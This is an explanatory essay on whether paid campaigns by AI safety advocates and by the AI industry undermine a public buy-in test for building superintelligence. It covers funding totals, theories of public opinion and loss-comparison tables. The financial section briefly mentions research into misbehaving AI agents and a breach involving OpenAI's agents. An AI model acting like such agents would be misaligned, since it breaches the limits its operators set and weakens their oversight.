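# Do AI safety advocates manufacture public opposition to AI? The symmetry objection to public buy-in tests

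## What the objection claims and what it answers

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, published a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The signatories want the prohibition to last until two conditions are met, one of which is public support. A buy-in test is a rule that allows superintelligence only if the public supports building it. People who raise the symmetry objection to such tests argue that safety advocates (groups that campaign for limits on advanced AI because of severe risks) engineer fear of AI just as the industry engineers enthusiasm for it, so neither the fear nor the enthusiasm should count.

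### The 2025 statement

The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad agreement among scientists that the work will be done "safely and controllably". O'Brien (2025), in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, also quotes the preamble, which describes superintelligence as AI that can outdo all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks". The announcement on the Future of Life Institute (FLI) website, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, uses the looser phrase "most cognitive tasks". The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. By June 2026, FLI listed 134,015 signatures.

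Both conditions have to hold, so even strong public support could not lift the ban unless scientists also agreed that the work was safe. It is less clear how anyone would establish public buy-in, because the sentence gives no threshold for "strong", no list of countries whose citizens would have to agree, and no method for finding out whether they do.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the statement, described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". FLI's president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, was more open about persuasion, telling O'Brien that it was important to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government steps in. FLI released a poll the same day as the statement, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation. The organisation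 that wants to make public consent a condition is therefore also trying to change public opinion, which is the basis for the objection.

The buy-in condition is also vulnerable from the industry side, because a company whose permission to build depends partly on public support has a reason to buy that support. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) describes political committees, backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump, that seek to minimise restrictions on the industry. *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI* (Wilkins, 2026), a scornful piece, portrays executives as convinced that feel-good messaging can cure the public's dislike of their products. If they are right, approval could rise with no change in how safe the technology is, and a poll would count the rise as buy-in.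 A defender of the test therefore needs a rule for discounting support that money produced, and an opponent can then ask whether that rule discounts opposition too.

### Where the objection comes from

The charge behind the objection predates the statement. In March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Later that year, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt responded to both letters that December in *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, published in Techdirt.

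Weiss-Blatt traced the funding to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members try to do the most good per dollar. Some of its donors are the largest funders of work on existential risk from AI, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Weiss-Blatt counted half a billion dollars from the movement's organisations since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. By Weiss-Blatt's account, Open Philanthropy also supplied over 90 percent of the Center for AI Safety's funds, and Elon Musk supplied nearly 90 percent of FLI's. Weiss-Blatt calls the whole arrangement a well-oiled "x-risk" machine.

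The half-billion is the total for a whole field, not an advertising budget. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the donors spent a decade funding nonprofits and grants that urged elite institutions to take the risk seriously, then changed strategy and began paying for social media videos. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI grants at Open Philanthropy, writes in *lukeprog's quick takes* that public argument is a small part of the work needed, and credits most progress to people behind the scenes. A grantmaker has an interest in describing the work that way, but the newspaper's account agrees with the description. Weiss-Blatt took the figures from the funders' websites and public donation databases, so much of this money was public, which weakens any charge of concealment.

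Weiss-Blatt's chronology of the panic also includes many events that no donor paid for. In 2022, a Google engineer announced that a chatbot was sentient. In early 2023, a New York Times columnist published an unnerving conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and newspapers then competed for the most outlandish headline.

The charge about tactics is separate from the charge about money. According to a summary in the newsletter Ben's Bites, Weiss-Blatt reported that two groups, the Campaign for AI Safety and the Existential Risk Observatory, ran surveys to find which wordings alarmed which people. The surveys reportedly found that "dangerous AI" worked better on Republicans and "superintelligent AI" worked better on Democrats.

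In November 2025, about three weeks after the FLI statement, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI and crypto czar, made all this into a political slogan. He argued on X that public distrust of AI was not organic and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks based the charge on Weiss-Blatt's research, which by then put the philanthropists' spending at more than $1 billion, and on a poll comparison. In China, 83 percent of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39 percent in the United States. Sacks attributed the gap to "propaganda money".

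Two percentages are not enough to support that conclusion, because China and the United States differ in their press, government and recent economic history as well as in their philanthropists. Sacks also said at Davos two months later that optimism about AI is "a lot lower" in Western countries generally, according to Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026). Any explanation of that pattern has to apply to all of those countries.

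A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, replied that the organisation believes scientific progress has "drastically improved human well-being", sees huge potential in AI alongside "some unprecedented risks", and supports nonpartisan work on managing those risks. The quoted reply defends the organisation's motives but does not dispute the sums or address the charge that its grants had made Americans more negative about AI.

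Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a newsletter on effective altruism, did address the causal charge. Adelstein told Roytburg that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires talk about. Adelstein added that a risk is no less real because some rich people believe in it. Weiss-Blatt's diagram of the field shows hundreds of separate organisations, which Weiss-Blatt sees as a movement run from the top down and Adelstein sees as "more fragmented and less sinister".

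Some of the campaigners' sharpest critics have supplied evidence that supports Adelstein. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, complains in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026) that organisations survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI. Yet he also reports that the extinction argument largely failed in a large British study of such messages. Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, in an entry that Reletter's *AI PANIC* reproduces, likewise describes extinction narratives as having "failed to resonate with the public". The message most closely tied to the donors can therefore explain only a little of the opposition that existed up to early 2026. Ng worries that campaigners will switch to warfare, the environment, jobs and harm to children, which move people more. But many others also raise those subjects, so it becomes harder to tell whose message turned people against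 AI.

The extinction argument did reach a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post about the danger. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes millions of people learning that AI researchers routinely put odds on human extinction. Trump officials responded by attacking the philanthropists, and a Pentagon account posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini (2026) observes in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that hostility to AI seems to have grown since those attacks began.

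By then both sides were making the accusation. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts from X and sorted them into nine lines of attack on safety advocates, each of which spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Johnston attributes much of the traffic to accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups, and concludes that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". Johnston sides with the safety advocates but grants that they have many well-funded groups, and reports heavy posting from commentators with no known link to the industry. Because Johnston picked out accounts that were already promoting the story, the analysis can show that industry figures joined the backlash but not what share of it they produced.

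### Organisations and terms

A handful of names recur throughout the dispute. On the safety side they are:

- Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy: Moskovitz's grantmaker and by Weiss-Blatt's count the field's largest funder by far.
- The Future of Life Institute: founded in 2014, the organiser of the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement.
- The Center for AI Safety: the publisher of the 2023 statement on extinction.
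- ControlAI: a British nonprofit that pays YouTube creators for videos about AI risk.
- The Seismic Foundation: a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety.

On the industry's side:

- OpenAI and Meta: AI developers that back political committees.
- Andreessen Horowitz: a venture capital firm that funds some of the political advocacy against AI regulation.
- Leading the Future: a political committee with industry money behind it.
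- Innovation Council Action: another advocacy group with industry ties.
- Alliance for the Future: an anti-regulation group that Johnston classes as "dark money", the usual term for political spending by donors whom the public cannot identify.

Anthropic belongs on neither list because it sells AI and its early investors included Moskovitz and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, two of the safety movement's main donors. The political committees accuse safety advocates of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. The other developers do not always oppose the advocates. Johnston notes that in September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk joined Anthropic's Dario Amodei in endorsing ways to pace the most advanced AI development.

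Two kinds of American organisation matter here because they follow different rules on disclosing donors. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend without limit on elections if it acts independently of candidates and discloses its donors. Sacks launched one for AI in 2026. A 501(c)(4) nonprofit is an advocacy organisation that can engage in politics and generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly. The National Rifle Association and the Sierra Club are examples. A donor who wants privacy can give to a 501(c)(4), which can then give to a super PAC, whose filings will show only the nonprofit's name.

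Astroturfing means hiding a sponsor so that a paid campaign looks like spontaneous citizen action. In the 1990s, the tobacco company Philip Morris paid for the National Smokers Alliance, which presented itself as a movement of ordinary smokers. A video that openly names its sponsor is paid persuasion but not astroturfing.

Manufactured opinion is opinion produced by concealment, deception or sheer spending, rather than by reasons or experience that people could weigh for themselves. Ng argues that some businesses hired too many people during the pandemic and later blamed AI for layoffs it had not caused. If Ng is right, anyone who came to fear AI because of those announcements holds an opinion produced by deception, although no safety advocate was involved. Sheer spending is the hardest part of the definition to apply, because an advertisement with a large budget can also make a good argument.

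### Three claims in one

The symmetry objection runs together three claims that need different kinds of support:

- The factual claim: funded campaigns caused the public's opposition to AI.
- The comparative claim: the two sides' resources and tactics are alike.
- The normative claim: a buy-in test is therefore worthless.

Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false. Suppose safety groups' videos had turned much of the public against superintelligence, the groups had put their names on every video, and the industry had spent ten times as much through front organisations. The factual claim would be true but the comparative claim false, and a buy-in test might still work if its designers found a way to discount the covert spending. Proving the factual claim requires an estimate of what people would have thought without the campaigns, which a list of grants cannot provide.

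The comparative claim can be true while the factual claim is false. Two sides could spend the same amount and use the same tricks, yet persuade almost nobody. People might oppose superintelligence because an employer replaced a colleague with software, or because they distrust the companies. A poll would then still measure something worth knowing. Johnston's findings bear mainly on the comparative claim, because they concern who pushes a message, not whether it changed anybody's mind.

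A buy-in test could also be worthless in a country where neither side had spent any money. People may be unable to form a settled view of a technology that nobody has built, or their answers may change with the wording of the question. The normative claim's conclusion would then be right, but not for the reason the claim gives.

The factual and comparative claims together do not establish the normative one. Somebody could grant that donors on both sides shaped public opinion, with equal budgets and the same methods, and still hold that the resulting opinion should count. To conclude that the test is worthless, the objector also needs the premise that opinion loses its authority when people form it under paid persuasion from two sides. Weiss-Blatt's 2023 article could not have supplied that premise for the test, which FLI proposed almost two years later, and Sacks's charge was about distrust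 of AI in general rather than the test.

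## Would paid persuasion on both sides void a buy-in test?

Once the objector supplies the missing premise, that opinion loses its authority when people form it under paid persuasion, the normative claim runs like this:

1. Safety advocates' paid campaigns produce much of the public's opposition to superintelligence.
2. Industry campaigns produce, or will produce, much of the public's support for it.
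3. Opinion that people form under paid persuasion has no authority over whether anyone should build superintelligence.
4. A buy-in test gives authority to whatever opinion people hold on the day of the test.
5. Therefore a buy-in test is worthless.

Even if premises 1 and 2 are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because "much of" doesn't mean "all of". If paid campaigns account for 20 points of a 70 percent majority against superintelligence, the other 50 points don't come from them, and whoever designs the test could adjust the threshold instead of scrapping the test. The objector can reply that campaigns influence everybody's opinion. But for that reply to work, premise 3 has to disqualify even a person who saw one advertisement and then thought about the subject for a year. Premise 4 is also weaker than it looks, because it describes a snap poll better than a vote after months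 of open argument.

Even a successful objection might change less than its supporters hope, because the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Statement on Superintelligence* lists scientific consensus as a separate condition. Without the public buy-in condition, the prohibition would depend on scientists alone. If the prohibition were dropped too, companies would continue without asking anyone, and Hardin reports FLI's complaint that they already proceed without "broad public consent". Disqualifying opinion on both sides would therefore favour companies already building AI, even though the rule is formally even-handed.

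### Hypocrisy

This dispute is heated largely because campaigners are accused of hypocrisy for warning that companies will buy public support while they themselves pay for messages. Long before the argument about AI, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas (2006) wrote in *Political Communication in Media Society* that public interest groups tend to use corporate communications methods, just as lobbyists do.

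Campaigners' hypocrisy doesn't affect whether a buy-in test is sound, just as a politician who overspends can still be right that elections need spending limits. It does affect who should run the test. A group that pays for videos against superintelligence shouldn't write the survey question, choose the date or announce the result, and neither should a company that sells AI. If advocates discount the support that industry paid for but count the opposition that donors paid for, the remedy is to apply the same rule to both.

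### Debunking

A debunking argument uses the cause of a belief to cast doubt on it. If that cause would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, the fact that people hold the belief is no evidence for it.

Suppose, for illustration, that without any campaigns, the chance of majority opposition to superintelligence would be 60 percent if the technology were dangerous and 20 percent if it were safe. Opposition would be three times as likely in the dangerous case, so an observer who started with even odds should move to three to one that the technology is dangerous. If advocates' campaigns raised the chances to 80 and 60 percent, the ratio would fall to 1.33 and opposition would be weak evidence of danger. It would stop being evidence only if the campaigns made it equally likely in both cases.

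So the debunker has to show that the campaigns would have worked equally well if superintelligence had been safe. Large budgets don't show that, and neither do experiments in which a message changed people's minds. Campaigns that publicise real test failures, unlike those that invent them, have more material when systems fail more tests.

The debunker's strongest support comes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that political persuasion works like commercial advertising. He thought repeated assertion counts for more than argument, and that even the accurate facts that reach the public are selected to serve somebody's purpose. But he believed no advertisement could sustain the sales of a bad cigarette in the long run, because shoppers find out whether a product is any good, whereas the public cannot try out many fateful political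 decisions without risking much. Smokers could judge the taste of a cigarette but took decades to learn about the cancer, so even trying a product may not reveal its harms. This strengthens the point about superintelligence, which nobody can sample in advance and whose effects people might misread even as they happened.

Habermas is more hopeful. He argues that unequal resources need not distort the public's considered opinion, provided that the media are independent and citizens can answer back. Under those conditions, even powerful actors end up contributing issues, facts and arguments. He sees the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a failure of this process, and was struck less by the White House's skill in presenting the war than by the absence of any effective competing account. On this view, persuasion is dangerous when it comes from only one side, and the rivalry that the objector complains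 about is closer to a safeguard.

Some experimental evidence supports Habermas's optimism. He cites work by the political scientist Michael Neblo, who asked people for their views on issues such as affirmative action, had them debate in groups five weeks later, and questioned them individually after another five weeks. Their opinions moved in one direction instead of polarising, and they became better informed. Habermas concedes that small groups offer only limited support for claims about whole nations, where most people hear political argument through media and cannot reply. Two misleading campaigns also don't add up to an accurate picture. Someone who hears one side exaggerate the chance of extinction and the other exaggerate the cures AI could bring may learn very little.

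Debunking has a further limit, because it treats opinion as evidence. The scientific condition already addresses whether superintelligence is safe. The buy-in condition exists mainly because everybody would bear the risk, and people are entitled to a say in risks that others impose on them. Deception can invalidate consent, but showing that a refusal was based on deception does not create consent. A patient who agrees to an operation because the surgeon lied has not consented. A patient who refuses because a neighbour told frightening stories has still refused, and a surgeon who learns that the stories were false may argue with the patient but may not operate.

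Unlike a patient, who refuses only for themselves, a public that votes no also refuses for the minority who wanted to go ahead, some of whom may be dying. Manufactured opposition can therefore wrong people it never persuaded.

### Whether there is a public will to corrupt

The most radical version of the objection is that no public will exists until somebody creates it. The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that people respond to pictures in their heads of a world too large for them to see, and that whoever supplies the pictures can manufacture consent. As part of the remedy, he proposed that independent experts establish the facts for those who decide. Lippmann would have doubted FLI's public condition, though its scientific condition is close to what he proposed.

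Schumpeter went further and argued that on most national questions, what the people want is a result of politics rather than its starting point. Politicians, economic interests and idealists can all create those wants, and his argument does not depend on which of them does. This is the symmetry objection in a very pure form, some eighty years before anyone raised it about superintelligence.

Schumpeter did not think all opinion was manufactured. He thought people judge fairly well what they know at first hand, such as their families, trades and towns. By that measure, an office worker's view of AI in the office deserves more trust than the same worker's view of superintelligence, which is what a buy-in test would record. Schumpeter also admitted in a footnote that genuine wants owe something to past propaganda, and that the distinction between a genuine and a manufactured will is difficult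 and does not fit every case. Anyone who proposes to discard only the manufactured part of public opinion needs a clearer distinction than Schumpeter could give.

If Schumpeter was right that political persuasion manufactures the popular will, the objection applies to every national election. Candidates on both sides pay for advertising, and most voters know far less about foreign policy than about their own jobs, yet few people conclude that the results should not count. Schumpeter accepted this consequence and redefined democracy as a system in which leaders compete for votes to win the power to decide. A follower of his could consistently drop the buy-in test and leave superintelligence to elected politicians, whom voters could remove if they disliked the outcome, though that would be little comfort after a disaster. But Schumpeter also suspected that holding more referendums would show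 more clearly the limits of manufacturing public opinion, so it is awkward to cite him as a reason not to hold one.

The political scientist Lisa Disch accepts much the same facts about voters but draws a friendlier conclusion. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), she argues that elected officials and advocacy groups always shape the demands they claim to represent. Her example is leaded petrol. Americans in the 1970s did not start worrying about lead in their fuel on their own. Campaigners, who were right about lead, created the opposition to it and persuaded people to pay more for unleaded petrol.

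Disch adds that the wealthy are the people most likely to organise without outside help, when they feel their property is under threat. A rule that counted only spontaneous opinion would therefore favour them. She still distinguishes representation from manipulation, which she identifies with staged pretence. Her example is the American and British leaders who, by her account, pretended to investigate whether to invade Iraq when they had already decided to do so. By the same standard, a company or charity that invented a citizens' movement would be guilty of manipulation.

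It helps less with sheer spending, because a sponsor who openly outspends everyone else ten to one isn't pretending anything. *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (Disch, 2011) proposes measuring legitimacy by reflexivity, which is roughly how far a political system lets people notice and contest how others shape their views. Spending would fail that measure if it kept replies from being heard. Checking this in practice is a separate problem, but a more promising one than searching for opinions that nobody has influenced.

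### The cost of each mistake

Even if the objection succeeds and nobody can tell bought opinion from genuine opinion, someone still has to decide whether companies may build. Manufactured support and manufactured opposition lead to different mistakes, though the objector treats them as equivalent.

| | Building would go well | Building would end in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Test allows building** | Correct | Wrongful permission (the danger from manufactured support) |
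| **Test keeps the ban** | Wrongful block (the danger from manufactured opposition) | Correct |

Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe, *C* the loss from a wrongful permission and *B* the loss from a wrongful block. Building has an expected loss of *pC*, and a ban has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*B*. Without a usable test, building is the better choice only when *p* is below *B*/(*B* + *C*). If a wrongful permission causes ten times the loss of a wrongful block, that threshold is about 9 percent. If the losses are equal, it is 50 percent.

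The next table compares the expected loss under four rules, using invented figures. In this example, building has a 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Campaigns corrupt the simple-majority test equally in both directions, so it wrongly allows building 20 percent of the time and wrongly blocks it just as often. A strong-majority test wrongly allows building only 5 percent of the time but wrongly blocks it 40 percent of the time.

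| Cost of wrongful permission | Cost of wrongful block | Build without asking | Never build | Simple majority | Strong majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 5 | 11 | **4.5** |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | **20** | 22.5 |
| 10 | 100 | **5** | 50 | 11 | 20.25 |

Although the campaigns are equally corrupting in every case, the best rule depends on which mistake is worse. If catastrophe is far worse than blocking, the strong-majority test does best, narrowly ahead of a permanent ban, and the simple-majority test does worse than either. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the simple-majority test does best. If blocking is worse, companies should go ahead without asking the public.

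Suppose the campaigns distort public opinion so much that the poll is no better than a coin toss. With losses of 100 and 10, deciding by coin toss has an expected loss of 27.5, compared with 5 for never building and 50 for building without asking. Someone who thinks public opinion is worthless and catastrophe is the greater evil should therefore want a longer ban. To conclude instead that companies may build, the objector has to argue about probabilities and losses, and the symmetry of the campaigns doesn't help with either.

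It also matters whose losses go into the calculation. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks), concludes that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. That is a reason not to let executives set the threshold alone, though it would also apply to selfish voters.

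### Delay, rivals and the status quo

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends the view that blocking is the worse mistake. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and ageing that superintelligence might cure. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

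His simplest model gives people an average of 40 more years of life without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, assuming medicine could then hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Wrongly blocking superintelligence would take 1,360 years of expected life from each person, and wrongly permitting it would take 40. The formula above gives a threshold of 1,360/1,400, so building it would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of universal death stayed below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33 percent.

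These results count only people alive now. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he set aside an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk and that other important factors remain. Giving weight to future generations would make extinction a far greater loss and lower the threshold. Even for people alive now, an average leaves out a lot, because it would be strange to accept a 97 percent chance of dying soon for a 3 percent chance of a very long life. Bostrom's more cautious models allow for some of this reluctance to gamble.

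He also doesn't conclude that companies should always launch at once. Waiting is worthwhile where safety research keeps reducing the risk, though in most of his scenarios for no more than a few years. The most valuable time to wait is after developers have a capable system and before they release it, because researchers can then study the system itself. Once safety tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, the best plan is a rule that responds to the results rather than a fixed date. This is a better criticism of a buy-in test than the symmetry objection, since the public might ignore the safety tests even if nobody had paid to influence its opinion.

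Bostrom also observes that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, while the young and healthy have less to lose by waiting. A majority who are comfortable could vote for delay while others die. But his comparison with surgery also supports requiring public buy-in, because a surgeon needs the patient's agreement even when the odds favour operating.

Bostrom warns that a pause could drive the work underground or towards less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. If a rival would build an equally risky system anyway, a ban prevents less harm but also forfeits fewer benefits, so the threshold for *p* stays the same. But a more reckless rival can make building the better choice. With a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and costs of 100 and 10 as before, building has an expected cost of 10 and a ban has an expected cost of 9. If there is an even chance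 that a rival will build first under the ban, at a 20 percent risk, the ban's expected cost rises to 14.5.

A national ban that rivals ignore could therefore do harm, even if the public sincerely supports it. But people who expect superintelligence to arrive eventually don't have to favour building it now. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Its researchers think nobody can prevent superintelligence, but governments and companies could delay it until 2040. Their proposal would slow research, require more transparency from AI laboratories and spread power among more companies and countries.

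Opponents of a ban can also reply that putting the burden of proof on builders may be status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a way to detect this bias. People who think that raising some quantity would be bad, and that lowering it would be bad too, should explain why the present level is the best one available. Bostrom and Ord's example is human intelligence. Many people object to a safe method of increasing it, but hardly anyone wants to reduce it.

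For AI, the question is whether the world would be better off with less capable systems than it has today. Some safety advocates would say yes, which passes the test. Others could say that today's AI is useful but that a large further increase carries a risk of extinction. Bostrom and Ord allow an argument from risk, but they insist on counting unexpected benefits as well as unexpected harms. They also acknowledge that their test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, and superintelligence would be among the largest. The philosopher Steve Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord believed, and that they overlooked one way of meeting its burden of proof.

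Bostrom and Ord propose a stricter version, the double reversal test. In their example, poison in the water supply threatens to dull everyone's mind, and a permanent gene therapy exactly offsets the damage. Years later the poison is about to clear, which will leave people cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Nobody would add more poison to prevent that, so the original objection to greater intelligence looks like bias.

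A parallel case for AI turns out differently. A worldwide hardware fault cripples AI, and engineers write far stronger algorithms to keep performance at today's level. Once the fault clears, those algorithms will amount to superintelligence unless somebody restrains them first. People who were merely attached to the default should leave the algorithms alone. Safety advocates would presumably want to restrain them, so their position doesn't depend on which outcome is the default. That position may still be mistaken, but an opponent has to show that by arguing about the danger.

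### Reversibility

Reversibility is a sounder basis for the burden of proof. If campaigners frighten the public into a needless ban, people can lift it once they learn more, but if companies talk the public into a disastrous launch, there may be nobody left to reconsider, or no way to take back control. Schumpeter granted that the public often reaches sensible views in time, but he worried that history consists of short-run situations, some of which change the course of events permanently.

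Repeating the test adds to the asymmetry, because opponents of building have to win every time while an industry campaign has to win only once. Suppose a test wrongly allows building 5 percent of the time and officials hold it every year. If the results are independent, the chance that it wrongly allows building at least once in ten years is about 40 percent.

This principle can also protect existing technology. If hospitals depended on a superintelligence, switching it off might also do permanent harm, so advocates ought to demand strong public support for the shutdown.

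The argument is weakest for those who would die during the delay. About 62 million people die each year, by Bostrom's figure, and no later vote could correct the mistake of delaying for those whom superintelligence would have saved. Extinction would still be worse on most views, because it would kill everyone and leave no future generations. But since both mistakes are partly irreversible, the choice between them has to depend on how bad and how likely each one is.

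Building may also be easier to reverse than the argument assumes. Bostrom notes that superintelligence could arrive through many small advances rather than in a single launch. Companies could then withdraw an advance that went badly, and the public could judge from experience, as Schumpeter's shoppers do. But nobody knows beforehand which advance will be the last one people can reverse.

Bans can be harder to lift than the argument assumes. Bostrom lists several ways a ban could persist or do damage. A temporary moratorium could become permanent, enforcement could require a powerful control apparatus, or chips and algorithms could keep improving during the ban, so that lifting it causes a sudden and more dangerous jump in AI capabilities. FLI's statement sets no deadline for asking the public again, so a prohibition could outlast the opposition that justified it.

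## What the financial records show about each side's spending

The claim that the two sides have similar resources and tactics depends partly on how much each side spends. Published totals range from tens of millions of dollars to tens of billions, mostly because they include different things. Some include money that donors have only pledged, or that organisations have raised but not spent. Others count the same dollar again each time it moves between related groups.

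### Totals for the safety movement

Weiss-Blatt's published total rose from half a billion dollars in 2023 to $883 million in a later summary. Weiss-Blatt then wrote on X that both figures had omitted $665 million belonging to FLI. Adding this one organisation's money raised them to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, more than doubling the first. Nearly all of the $665 million came from a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, the creator of Ethereum. FLI can spend a gift of that size over decades, so the amount is weak evidence of what FLI has spent so far.

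Weiss-Blatt's October 2026 map, "Nearly $3 Billion", reaches $2.879 billion by adding past grants, transfers between affiliates and projected commitments for 2026. This is a reasonable way to show who is connected to whom, but a poor way to measure spending. If a foundation gives $10 million to a fund that passes it all to a charity, the two transactions add up to $20 million, although the charity has only $10 million to spend. Projected commitments also inflate the total, since they may never become grants. Gifts from anonymous donors, however, would be missing from it.

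The map also covers a whole field, most of which does not address the public. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* cites an estimate that the grantmaker spent about $336 million on AI safety between 2017 and 2024, roughly 12 percent of the $2.8 billion it gave away. Much of the field's money pays for research. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the research nonprofit obtained those commitments in 2025 from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and others. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, lists $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026 alone on its *Funders* page. Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that a $36 million grant funds Redwood Research, which investigated a breach involving OpenAI's agents.

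Research money could still shape opinion indirectly. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes how a decade of grants created a pipeline of people who went on to jobs in AI laboratories, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Journalists quote such people and report findings about misbehaving agents. This is a fair reason to consider research spending, but it applies equally to the scientists AI companies employ. Anyone who counts Redwood's budget as persuasion should also count the industry's far larger research budgets.

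### How the Bull Moose Project reached $5.9 billion

*The $43 Billion Machine*, from the conservative advocacy group Bull Moose Project, gives a much larger figure. It reports that effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic have already "deployed" $5.9 billion and committed another $37.8 billion.

The largest part of the $5.9 billion is the $3.9 billion that Coefficient Giving has granted across all causes. In July 2026, for example, it raised that year's allocation for charities recommended by GiveWell to $1 billion. GiveWell looks for cheap ways to save and improve lives in poor countries. If AI safety's 12 percent share up to 2024 held for the whole $3.9 billion, the field would have received about $470 million. The share may have risen since, but even if it had reached a third, about $2.6 billion would have gone to other causes.

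The total also includes more than $611 million in political giving, 99.8 percent of it to Democrats. The donors include Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and an early backer of OpenAI, and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix. Both have given to Democrats for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Grants and political giving total about $4.5 billion, and the summary does not itemise the remaining $1.4 billion.

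The $37.8 billion is a forecast of charitable giving. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, and the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. No one knows what those shares will be worth when the founders sell them. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks grantmakers to consider an 80 percent fall in the value of the leading AI companies within two years. That fall would cut a $37.8 billion pledge in shares to about $7.6 billion.

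The Bull Moose Project's press release rounds the first figure up to $6 billion spent "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes" and describes the founders' pledges as money for a "fight to manipulate American public opinion". Neither description fits a grant for malaria nets. The $43 billion roughly measures how rich these donors are and how much they might give away, but it is useless for estimating what they spend on changing minds about AI.

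### Seven figures for one industry network

Industry totals have the same weaknesses. Leading the Future is the largest network of super PACs opposed to strict AI regulation. Its lead committee passes money to Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. At least seven different totals for the network are in circulation.

| Figure | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
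| War chest at launch, August 2025 | About $100m | What the network said it had behind it |
| Announcement, April 2026 | Over $140m | Everything the network and its affiliates said they had raised |
| Listed gifts, April 2026 | $125m | Donations itemised in a legal complaint |
| Combined receipts, July 2026 | $75.8m | Money received by the three super PACs |
| Disbursements, late October 2026 | About $52m | Payments by the lead committee, including $40m to its own affiliates |
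| Candidate spending, mid-October 2026 | $28.4m | Money spent for or against candidates |
| Cash after the election | Just over $20m | Money left |

The launch and closing figures come from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and the April announcement comes from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog, itemised the gifts in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The July receipts come from Citation Needed, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. The disbursement figures come from Koltai (2026), *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, and the candidate spending figures come from Hashim and Irwin (2026), *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*.

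Journalists repeat the $125 million figure most, but it is probably wrong. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the lead committee held $31.5 million at the end of June. If the committee had received $125 million, it would have had to pay out more than $93 million by then, but Koltai found that it had paid out only about $52 million by late October.

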